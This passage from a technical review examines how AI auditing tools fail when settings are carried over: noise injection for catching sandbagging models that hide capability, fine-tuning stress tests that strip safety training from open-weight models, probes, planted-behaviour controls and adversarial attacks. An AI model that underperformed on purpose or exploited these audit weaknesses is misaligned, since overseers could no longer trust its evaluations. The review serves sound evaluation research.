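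| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31% | 58% | 1.87 |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28% | 41% | 1.46 |

An auditor who had learned from prompted models to expect a ratio of 2 could never have caught Cedar on BIG-Bench Hard, because even perfect accuracy would give a ratio of only 1.33. Noise raised Cedar's ratio to as much as 1.25 on the first two tasks, about what full recovery would give.

But the limited room for improvement does not fully explain the results. Full recovery would have given an average ratio of about 1.5 over the five cases, well above the measured average. Noise also often improved the same models when the password was present and no capabilities were hidden.

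Taylor and colleagues found a likely reason for these false alarms. Across models and tasks, the ratio was higher when a model had lost more accuracy relative to the original Llama-3.3-70B (a correlation of 0.74). The trend was similar with and without the password. The test therefore seems to detect underperformance, whether it comes from sandbagging or from accidental damage during fine-tuning. The test can still help an auditor learn what a model can do, but it does not show that the model is hiding anything.

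### Architecture, training or the form of the noise

Cedar and Oak share a base model, training style and type of noise, so the game alone cannot show which of these weakened the test. Later experiments help separate the three factors.

The architecture is probably not the main cause. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used noise injection as a comparison for their own method and tested it on Llama-3.3-70B, the base of both sandbaggers. They averaged over five trials, so their figures avoid the bias of picking the highest score:

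| Model told to sandbag | MMLU without noise | MMLU with noise | WMDP without noise | WMDP with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 14.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 30.3% | 49.0% |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 24.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |

Llama-3.3-70B gained 24 percentage points on MMLU after noise injection, so noise can disrupt prompted sandbagging in this model. However, the result was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 19 points between trials. On WMDP, the average score after noise was only about chance level.

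Results still vary by model family. GPT-OSS-20B was hiding some ability, since Niyigaba and colleagues raised its MMLU score to 63.7% with their own method, but noise lowered its scores on both benchmarks. An auditor who relied on noise would have seen the decline expected of a model that was not hiding any ability. The researchers tuned every method on a separate set of MMLU questions, so a setting copied from another model is not an obvious explanation for the failure.

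How a model learned to sandbag seems to matter more. Two password-locked Mistral models reached about 16% accuracy with noise, but 58% and 51% with five worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy with noise was close to zero on two models with a stronger lock called circuit breaking, which pushes a model's activations away from their normal values.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) support this with a different tool in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. They made the same three base models sandbag in four ways, using prompts, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. Resetting one direction in the activations at a single layer restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 cases across the first three methods, but failed at every layer in the circuit-broken models. Since the base models were the same, the architecture cannot explain the difference.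 The experiment changed activations rather than weights, so it is only indirect evidence about noise injection.

But a trained password lock does not always defeat noise injection, because both locked models in the original study had high ratios. Those ratios came from the best of many runs, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues report averages, and a few lucky runs can produce a high maximum even when the average is poor. The locks also differed. Cedar learned to copy the weaker model's full set of token probabilities, which may leave no separate mechanism for noise to break. A prompted model has an instruction in its prompt, and noise may make it follow that instruction less well. This fits the Mistral Large transcripts, where the noised versions stopped discussing the incentive, but nobody has tested the explanation directly on Cedar.

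The form of the noise is the hardest explanation to rule out. Low-rank noise revealed sandbagging in locked models in the original study and in prompted models at the Institute. But ordinary noise of the same size can push a layer's output in any direction, while rank-8 noise confines the change from each weight matrix to eight directions. Tice and colleagues compared the two forms only on Llama-3-8B, where they gave similar results. Running ordinary noise on Cedar and Oak, whose weights are public, would settle the question.

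These results make it hard to choose a positive control. An auditor could tell the audited model to sandbag and check that noise restores its score, but this shows only that the test can find prompted sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B would probably have passed this check, and the auditor would then have trusted the test on Cedar, where it barely worked.

On some models, even that control is unavailable. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave three small models the same instruction to underperform. Accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 45.1% to 43.8% on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 43.0% to 40.5% on Phi-3.5-mini. Full recovery on Qwen would multiply its sandbagged accuracy by only 1.03. An auditor who saw no improvement after adding noise might conclude that the test doesn't work on Qwen, when the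 model had hardly sandbagged.

Llama-3-8B did comply, but crudely, choosing option E for about half of the questions regardless of its content. When Cacioli rotated the options, the model's accuracy was 72% on questions where E was correct and 4% where A was correct. Noise may disrupt a habit like this much more easily than a trained imitation of a weaker model, so success on such a control could make the test look more sensitive than it is.

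## Fine-tuning stress tests of open-weight models

A fine-tuning stress test changes a model's weights deliberately, rather than at random as noise injection does. The evaluator continues training the model towards harmful behaviour and measures how much of its safety training survives. The settings include how long to train and how far each training step moves the weights. If the evaluator chooses them badly, the retraining has little effect and the model looks safer than it is.

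### Why evaluators retrain a model

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why open-weight models need a different kind of evaluation from closed models. The developer of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. Anyone can download an open-weight model, switch off the filters, train it further and keep a copy that the developer cannot recall. Evaluating the model as released therefore covers only part of the risk.

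Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning have consistently undone the best safety training and unlearning methods. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in other researchers' tests, the best result is resistance to several hundred steps. Each step usually processes a batch of examples, so the gap between these figures is smaller than it looks.

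Few developers publish fine-tuning stress tests of their open-weight models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers comprehensively evaluate what their models can do once safeguards are removed.

### How two claims of durability were overturned

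*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated attempts to retrain it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 25% on four-option questions, no better than guessing, after training with TAR to suppress its hazardous biology knowledge. One version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of retraining and used 28 tests, while a later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and uses up to 26 tests.

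Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of these tests with the original code and settings. Two of the tests had originally recovered nothing, and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each test five times with different random seeds, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The original figures fell within the range of the five runs, so an honest evaluator who ran each test once could easily have obtained them.

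The same thing happened with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise. The original test always used the training data in the same order, so it gave the same result every time. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the most harmful of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model at two of the three learning rates they tried.

The tests also succeeded more consistently against both defences with standard training software than with the developers' own. The first version of TAR failed even without retraining. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama-3's chat format and read the full replies, the model's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. An updated version fixed this weakness but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

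An evaluator could not have told from the final score alone whether the safeguard was durable or the training run had failed. The training record showed that the error jumped sharply in the first few steps of two tests that TAR seemed to resist. Qi and colleagues suspect that the retraining was damaging the model at that point. Testing the same settings on an undefended model would not necessarily have revealed the problem, since the defence itself seems to cause the instability.

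The main results reported the mean of all 28 original tests, which hid another failure. Two of the tests used a form of retraining that largely broke TAR. If the other 26 left accuracy at 25% and these two restored it to 60%, the mean would be 27.5%, which would look like success.

### A search for every model and test

*TamperBench* (Hossain et al., 2026) replaced fixed settings with a separate search for each model. It evaluated 21 models, including several with added defences, on nine tests. Six tests retrain the model on harmful material, two retrain it on harmless text to imitate accidental damage, and one alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights. The software ran 40 trials for each model on each of the eight retraining tests, using earlier results to choose the next settings, and produced 6,720 retrained models in total.

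A language model graded the replies to harmful requests. The score for a reply is

$$\text{harmfulness} = (1-r)\,\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the reply is. A refusal scores 0 and a fully detailed, persuasive answer scores 1.

Hossain and colleagues then discarded every trial in which the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning exam, had fallen by more than 10%, and reported the most harmful of the remaining trials. The limit matters because harsh retraining can produce a model that agrees to every request but answers few questions correctly. In a search without this limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

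Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, were no safer, reaching 0.86 and 0.93 in smaller searches on one of the tests.

The effect of post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, differed between families. These are average scores across the harmful tests from a second automated grader:

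| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Results from Qwen alone suggest that post-training gives some protection against harmful retraining, while results from Llama alone suggest the opposite. They differ partly because the score combines willingness with competence. According to the main grader, both versions of Llama 3 8B refused 10% of requests after retraining, but the post-trained version gave slightly more detailed answers. The post-trained Qwen3 4B refused more often than its base version (15% against 9%) and gave less detailed answers.

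Small models can look resistant for the same reason. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B averaged 0.76 on the main grader and the 8B version averaged 0.84, although they refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). The difference in refusals accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.08 gap, and the rest comes from the small model's poorer answers.

### What a shared or weaker test would miss

Evaluators need to run more than one kind of test, even if they search over settings. One test gave the highest (worst) score on 14 of the 21 models, but an evaluator who ran only that test would have missed the worst case on the other seven. The difference in score would often have been small, because the three most severe tests had average scores between 0.81 and 0.84.

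Hossain and colleagues searched for settings for every test except the one that alters the prompt's representation, because each run of that test took seven to eight times as much computing. They instead used settings that had worked well in an earlier study. This test raised harmfulness comparatively little on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. It may be a weaker test, or the borrowed settings may suit these models badly, and trying only one setting per model cannot show which explanation is right.

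The limits of the search also matter. Hossain and colleagues compared their full test with a weakened one that allowed less training and used little harmful material. They tuned a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B against the weakened test, and the defended model's harmfulness score fell to 0.07 on that test but was at least 0.82 on the full one. Both figures came from a search on the defended model, so careful tuning does not make up for a test that is too weak to represent the threat.

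The settings of defences may not transfer either. With settings based on the original papers, two defences cut the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama 3 8B models from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing among ten options. Hossain and colleagues searched for new settings for two other defences on each of three models, which reduced the capability loss in five of six cases. An evaluator who tunes only the retraining may therefore underrate a defence. However, no tuned defence withstood the full test in these experiments.

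The ranking of defences also changed as the benchmark developed. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues called Triplet the strongest defence of its type. In their revised results, the model with Triplet has the same average harmfulness under malicious retraining as the undefended model, 0.85.

### One setting for eleven models

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) took the opposite approach and retrained eleven models from four families with the same settings. It measured hazardous biology knowledge rather than willingness to answer. At regular intervals during retraining, the model's error rate on hazardous questions was multiplied by its accuracy on general ones, and the final score amounts to the average of these products. A model that keeps its safety for most of the retraining therefore scores higher than one that loses it immediately.

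Phi-3-mini came first with 0.358, and the Llama model with TAR came last with 0.145. The three leading models did consistently well across four kinds of training data, which suggests that a shared setting can support a rough ranking. But the four tests shared their other settings, so if those settings retrain Phi-3-mini inefficiently, it would look durable in all four. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-mini's training data may explain its resistance, and a search over settings for that model would help check this.

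Dahlgren and Muhamed tested the effect of one setting, batch size, on one model. Changing it moved the score of the undefended Llama 3.1 8B from 0.314 to 0.292. As they note, this is small compared with the spread across all eleven models. But a Llama 3 8B with a defence called Representation Rerouting scored 0.297, so the change in batch size is enough to reverse the two models' ranking if the defended model's score stays the same.

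TAR's average error rate on the hazardous questions was about 92%, but guessing among four options would give an error rate of only 75%. The model must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring software could read, and the software counted this as safety. Hossain and colleagues saw the same behaviour on MMLU-Pro, where the TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies. When a language model graded the text instead, accuracy rose from 18% to 24%, still far below the undefended model's 45%. TAR therefore damages the model's abilities, but part of the measured loss comes from the format of its answers.

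### Whether the search overstates harm

TamperBench selects the most harmful of 40 trials on the audited model, even in its two harmless-text tests. But a company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents does not try many settings and keep the most dangerous result. Averaging over the settings that ordinary users would choose would better estimate the risk of accidental damage.

Deliberate misuse differs because an adversary can also search and needs only one success. Casper and colleagues note that even a long retraining run may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so 40 attempts are affordable. The evaluator should therefore report the worst case and the search budget used to find it. Qi and colleagues compare this to burglary ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

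The search can also understate harm. TamperBench searches for the highest harmfulness and applies the capability limit only afterwards, so it can use trials on settings that damage the model too much to meet the limit, leaving fewer for settings that do meet it. It also holds some choices fixed. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a wider choice of optimisation algorithms did not raise the best score of about 0.63, but a larger set of harmful examples raised it to about 0.7.

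The remaining objection is that the highest of 40 scores is partly luck, as with the improvement ratio in noise injection. Scoring the winning model again on new harmful requests and exam questions is the remedy here too. Some of the luck will still show up in the second score, because a training run can happen to produce a model that really is unusually harmful, and the adversary can keep that model. Retraining from scratch with new seeds instead measures how often an adversary's attempt would succeed.

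Held-out scoring is unlikely to change the main conclusion. With 300 prompts and 40 equally harmful models, luck in the grading would raise the top score by at most about 0.04, which is small next to scores above 0.8. Held-out scoring matters more for comparisons between models. For example, the post-trained version of Qwen3 4B had a worst-case score of 0.85 and the base version had 0.89, a difference of 0.04.

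## What the failures have in common and where they differ

The table gives one example for each of the six kinds of tool.

| Tool | Setting | Tuned on | Tried on | Result | Warning to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | strength of the penalty | the model the probe came from | other Qwen and Gemma models | AUROC of 0.70 on maths prompts, against 0.78 for a probe with no penalty to tune | none |
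| Membership test for images | order α, share K, positions scored | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaMA Adapter v2 | AUROC of 0.57, against 0.70 at the best setting | none |
| Kernel test for unlearning | kernel width | small image classifiers | a diffusion model | F1 of about 0.8, against more than 0.9 at other widths on two of three datasets | none without a retrained model |
| Steering with function vectors | number of attention heads, layer, strength | mainly GPT-J | up to 36 models | 47% of model-task pairings reached half of the five-example accuracy, against 76% after a search | wrong answers to questions with known answers |
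| Noise injection | cut-off for the improvement ratio | mostly models prompted to sandbag | two models trained to sandbag | average ratio of 1.09, against about 2 for prompted models | none, and a control with prompted models had worked |
| Fine-tuning stress test | training settings and random seed | the TAR model, by its developers | the same model with five seeds | more than 60% accuracy on hazardous questions, where two original tests had found about 25% | a jump in the training error |

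Most of these failures are partial. Noise injection comes closest to failing completely, and the fine-tuning test shows that a setting can be fragile even on the model its developers chose it for. In four of the six examples, nothing in the tool's output indicated a problem. Researchers noticed the failure because they already knew the right answer, which an auditor of someone else's model usually doesn't know.

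### Recurring causes

Fixed kernel widths, steering coefficients and noise levels cause trouble when the quantities they apply to change size between models. Rescaling helps, but sometimes only a little. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) extends relative representations to every layer of a model. When Alpman and Altun tested this method, scaling each layer to the same length raised the typical AUROC after transfer from 0.712 to 0.735. Their own rotated mean-shift probes were still 0.147 better, so scale explained only a small part of the gap.

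A fixed location causes problems because the best layer depends on both the model and what the auditor is looking for. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studies models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The basic version reads layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. On six copies of that model, each trained to keep a different word secret, its descriptions revealed the word more reliably when it read an earlier layer.

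The number of tokens to read at once has no single best value either. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over stretches of text to reduce computation. Longer stretches made the secret word harder to recover, because it showed up mainly at the start of a reply. Longer stretches also made invented facts easier to spot, until the stretch grew longer than the invented passage.

Thresholds fail when the auditor calibrates them on a different kind of text from the text being audited. Alpman and Altun's transferred probes still ranked XSTest's prompts well, but with the wrong threshold they raised false alarms on 31% of the safe prompts. Thresholds set to catch between 50% and 90% of the unsafe prompts reduced that rate to between 0.2% and 9.8%.

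Unequal search can make equally safe models look different. If an auditor tries 40 settings on one model and a single borrowed setting on another, the second model will tend to look safer. Similarly, a defence will tend to look more effective than it is when its developers tune it carefully but attack it only once.

Auditors can also search thoroughly but for the wrong thing. Cross-validation on the original model picks a probe that works well on that model, but not necessarily on others, and a map that fits the anchor sentences better can transfer probes worse. Bazzani and Mossing trained their describing models by rewarding descriptions that let a second model reconstruct the activation. The reward kept improving over 500 rounds of training, but two of the auditing abilities they measured declined after about 100. An auditor who used the reward to decide how long to train would have got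 a worse tool for those tasks.

### Telling a bad setting from a bad method

If a tool finds nothing on a new model, the auditor can retune it for that model using cases with known answers, choosing the setting on half of the cases and testing it on the other half. If the retuned tool works on the second half, the inherited setting caused the failure. If a wide search finds no setting that works, the method is probably unsuitable for that model.

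The second half matters because the best of many results is partly due to luck. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, the AUROC of a useless tool has a standard error of about 0.06. If the auditor tried 100 settings and the results were independent, the best AUROC would average about 0.65. Neighbouring settings usually give similar results, so the real bias is smaller, but it could still be mistaken for a partial recovery.

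Function vectors had both problems. Searching over settings made many of the pairings work, but about a quarter still failed. Outside the first Llama family and Pythia, DoLa's problem was mainly the method itself. Da Silva and colleagues could not fix this by tuning, but they found a likely reason for it. Such an explanation is valuable because a failed search alone cannot rule out untried settings.

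Steering vectors can have a similar limit. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but each often pushed individual replies the wrong way, and none was clearly best. The researchers conclude that steering is unreliable when no single coherent direction represents the behaviour, a problem that changing the prompts would not fix.

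Some searches are too limited to show whether a better setting would have worked. Bakker and Louizos found that every probe they moved to Llama-3.2-3B from another model was weak at recognising true statements. Choosing the depth again did not fix this, but they used validation data from the source models. A depth tuned on the Llama model itself might have done better.

The auditor should also check whether the change of model caused the failure. Alpman and Altun used probes trained on short prompts to look for hidden instructions in 300 documents of about 4,000 tokens each. The AUROC of the transferred probes fell to between 0.72 and 0.76, but probes used on their original model reached only 0.77, so most of the loss came with the longer text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.84, so the documents did contain a usable signal.

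A fix can improve a probe on one task and make it worse on others, so testing it on a single task can mislead an auditor. Alpman and Altun suspected that logistic probes transferred badly because they relied on directions that the anchor sentences did not cover. Removing those directions raised the AUROC by 0.066 on true statements but lowered it by 0.091 on XSTest and 0.121 on maths problems, so they dropped the idea.

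### Positive and negative controls

Auditors need cases with known answers to retune a tool or to check that it works at all. They can get positive controls in several ways.

One way to test an auditing tool is to plant the behaviour it should find. Researchers have trained models to sandbag unless given a password, and have added leaks to models that should not have any. Bazzani and Mossing planted a concept directly in the activations by adding a steering vector for one of 58 concepts at layer 12, then checked whether the tool's descriptions mentioned it. They also varied the vector's strength relative to the typical size of the activations. This is more informative than a single strong example because it shows how faint a signal the tool can detect.

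For membership tests, the controls are items known to be in the training data. These are easy to get when the training data is public and hard to get for a closed model. Items that a model can reproduce word for word or pixel for pixel are the easiest to identify, but a membership test is also most likely to detect them.

Reference sets serve the same purpose for unlearning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either an outside auditor prepares the sets and requires the developer to train on one of them, or the developer supplies the sets for the auditor to archive. The second option is simpler, but the auditor has to trust the developer about which items the model trained on.

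As a negative control, Zhang and colleagues ran their kernel test on a network with random weights, which had not learned from any image. As expected, the scores for the training and unseen images largely overlapped. In the trained network, the training images scored clearly higher than the unseen ones.

### How many controls are enough

Suppose a tool detects a planted behaviour with probability $p$. The chance that it finds all $n$ independent cases is $p^n$. The lowest detection rate that the result supports at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

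$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The detection rate that gives a tool a 5% chance of ten detections in ten cases is $p = 0.05^{0.1} = 0.74$. A tool that misses a quarter of all cases would therefore still have a more than 5% chance of detecting all ten.

| Planted cases, all detected | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 24 | 88% |
| 59 | 95% |
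| 299 | 99% |

If the tool misses one case, the auditor needs 93 cases instead of 59 to support a detection rate of 95%. By the same arithmetic, finding no false alarms in 20 negative controls is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

These figures affect how far a clean report can be trusted. Suppose one in five audited models has a hidden behaviour and the tool raises false alarms on 5% of the others. If the tool detects 95% of real cases, a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 20% to 1.3%. If it detects 74%, the chance falls to 6.4%. If it has silently failed and flags 5% of models whether or not they have the behaviour, the chance stays at 20%.

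The formula assumes that the cases are independent and have the same detection rate. Fifty-nine prompts that trigger the same planted behaviour in one model provide strong evidence about that behaviour but little about others. Pooling across models is also risky. In the audit for leaks from later tokens, the test found all 24 planted leaks in each of eight models. These 192 detections in 192 cases would support a detection rate of at least 98%. But the same test found none on the Falcon-H1 models, so relying on controls from other models would have given false confidence.

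### Whether planted behaviours are too easy

One objection is that the behaviours researchers plant are simpler, stronger or more uniform than any a model would develop in ordinary training. The evidence from sandbagging supports this. Noise injection worked well on models instructed to underperform but barely worked on models that had learned to imitate a weaker model.

Where a signal is planted can also make a tool look better than it is. A version of Bazzani and Mossing's describing model that reads layers 8 to 35 detected injected concepts more often than the version that reads only layer 24. They call this unsurprising because they injected the concepts at layer 12.

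Planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones, which weakens the evidence from a passed control much more than from a failed one. If a tool cannot find an obvious planted behaviour, we have little reason to trust it with a subtle one. If it passes, the detection rate applies only to behaviours like the planted ones. Planting behaviours in different ways and at low strength makes the result apply more widely, though a natural behaviour may still resemble none of them. Planted cases can also be unusually hard, as when a red team trains a model to avoid detection.

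For some questions, auditors can avoid the problem by using natural cases instead of planted ones. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether one open-weight model derives from another. They used 21 public models with documented origins, which form 210 pairs, and their tests identified all 69 related pairs. These are not 69 independent trials, because many of the pairs share a model.

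### An exact test and its assumptions

Zhu and colleagues' main tests also avoid most of the problems with settings. They check whether two models started from separate random weights. The inner layers of a language model contain thousands of hidden units, and reordering these units along with their connections does not change the model's output. The random starting weights favour no order, and common training algorithms treat all units alike, so every order was equally likely to come out of training.

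Suppose an auditor measures how similar model A's weights are to model B's, then shuffles A's hidden units $T$ times and measures how similar each shuffled copy is to B. If the models are unrelated, the original A should be about as similar to B as the shuffled copies are. If $k$ of the copies are at least as similar to B as the original is, the p-value is $(k+1)/(T+1)$, as in SteerCheck. With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01.

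Zhu and colleagues also designed similarity measures whose distribution for unrelated models is known in advance. These need no shuffled copies and can give far smaller p-values.

Comparing a model with its own shuffled copies removes the need for a cut-off on the raw similarity. Earlier work found the plain distance between two models' weights unreliable because it was sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues used the same distance with shuffled copies, and it separated related from unrelated models. They suggest that shuffling effectively standardises the distance for each pair.

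The p-values are exact only if the models share an architecture and the training algorithm does not treat hidden units differently according to their position. Even then, the guarantee covers only false alarms. If someone fine-tunes a model and then shuffles its hidden units, the p-value is still valid, but the test will probably miss the relationship without any warning.

For such cases, and for models with different architectures, Zhu and colleagues use another test, which pairs the hidden units of the two models twice, using two linked sets of activations, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship.

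This second test has no exact p-value, so the researchers checked it on negative controls. Its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be when models are unrelated. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights. The results at four stages of training were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The last value is low, but if the four were independent, at least one would be that low by chance about 10% of the time.

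The more general test also reintroduces some settings. If a model lacks the type of layer the test needs, the auditor must first train a substitute to imitate the original layer, which requires choosing the substitute's width and training data.

### Checking that an evaluation still applies

An evaluation can stop working on a new model even if the tool is fine. Bazzani and Mossing wanted to know whether descriptions of activations reveal things that a model recognises but cannot report. They chose three facts about a text: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written and the native language of an essay's writer.

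The evaluation makes sense only if asking the audited model directly doesn't reveal these facts. The researchers therefore asked Qwen3-8B for each fact with 32 differently worded prompts, once with the text itself and once with only the descriptions of its activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording, so its activations seem to contain information that it didn't report when given the text.

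Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. An auditor who used these facts to test a describing model for Opus would learn little. Opus can already report most of what the descriptions could reveal, so a high score would not show access to hidden knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing recommend choosing new facts that the stronger model cannot reliably report.

Their other evaluations also require models that show particular behaviors. One tests whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, so it needs a model that sometimes follows such hints. Another needs a model that invents results without admitting it when a tool is broken. Checking for these behaviors is quick compared with a full audit. A similar check shows when a sandbagging control is useless, as with the Qwen model that barely underperformed when told to.

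### From hand-tuned attacks to AutoAttack

Researchers who study adversarial examples have dealt with tools with bad settings for longer than most auditors of language models. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. To test a defence, researchers attack it and report its robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right. If the attack is weak, the reported robust accuracy is too high and the defence looks stronger than it is.

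The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image $x$ in small steps:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f(x^{(k)})\right).$$

Here $f$ is a loss that is high when the classifier is wrong, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ keeps the total change within a limit $\epsilon$. Researchers used to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss by hand.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced these choices with rules that respond to the attack's progress. The attack starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$. At set points, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image found so far.

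They also replaced the usual loss, cross-entropy, because it depends on the scale of the classifier's outputs. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 10 and the next two classes 6 and 2. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but the probability of the correct class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. The new loss divides one difference between scores by another:

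$$\text{DLR} = \frac{b - c}{t_1 - t_3},$$

where $c$ is the score of the correct class, $b$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example it is −4/8 = −0.5 before the multiplication and −400/800 = −0.5 after it.

Croce and Hein combined two attacks, one using each loss, with two existing attacks of different kinds and called the result AutoAttack. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. They ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published classifiers without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. For classifiers that use randomness, they had to adapt the attacks, for example by averaging 20 gradients at each step.

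The combination matters as much as the automatic step size. One classifier's robust accuracy was 89% under the cross-entropy version and 0% under the version with the new loss. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, took a different approach and looked for signs that an attack had gone wrong. They defined six indicators:

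- The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it.
- The loss jumps around when the input barely changes.
- The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later, unsuccessful image.
- The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
- The attack fooled a stand-in model but not the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

The last indicator is a positive control that works for any classifier. With no limit on how much it can change the image, the attack could turn it into a picture from another class, so an adversarial example must exist, and an attack that cannot find one is broken.

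Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to repair earlier evaluations of several defences. For one defence, robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% after they fixed the gradient. Another defence's developers had attacked it with only 10 steps, and its robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0% with 100 steps. They also found that widely used software returned the last image instead of the best one, which made some successful attacks look like failures.

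The two automatic PGD attacks in AutoAttack could also fail. On a defence with very noisy gradients, they left robust accuracy at 35% and 28%, while the repaired attack reduced it to 9%. On six other published classifiers, the attacks failed the no-limit control on between two and ten of the ten images tested. The control was also small, so even success on all ten images would have supported only a success rate of at least 74%.

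The indicators also have settings, such as the limit on how much the loss can still be improving when the attack stops. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a run with no alarms doesn't prove a classifier is robust, since a stronger attack might still break it.

Later work describes further limitations. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard but repeats a warning that testing at a single limit $\epsilon$ can make a failed attack look like real robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports criticism that AutoAttack is sensitive to image resolution. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which tests and ranks attacks.

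Auditors can copy parts of this approach, but it suits some tools better than others. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the classifier on it and seeing the wrong answer, so researchers can combine many attacks and keep any success. The same is true of fine-tuning stress tests, because harmful answers from a retrained model show directly that the safeguard failed. A high score from a probe or a membership test is not proof in itself. If an auditor ran 20 independent probes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and reported any alarm, 64% of harmless inputs would set off at least one.

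## Fixing settings before the audit

Pre-registration means making a dated record of a study's settings, analyses and decision rules before seeing its results. Medical researchers adopted it early, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted it later, when many of their published results failed to replicate. In 2015, a large collaboration reported that it had repeated a set of published psychology studies and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals.

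### Undisclosed flexibility

Part of the problem was undisclosed flexibility in how researchers collected and analysed data. They have to decide when to stop collecting data, which results to exclude, which outcome to measure and which statistical test to run, and each decision may have several reasonable options. Researchers who decide after seeing the results can end up choosing the combination that gives the answer they hoped for, even without meaning to, and readers see only that combination.

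In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that experiments on AI models make this worse, because researchers have many reasonable choices and another run takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro sorts these choices into seven groups, ranging from selecting the model and wording the prompt to retrying failed responses, excluding outliers and deciding which results to publish.

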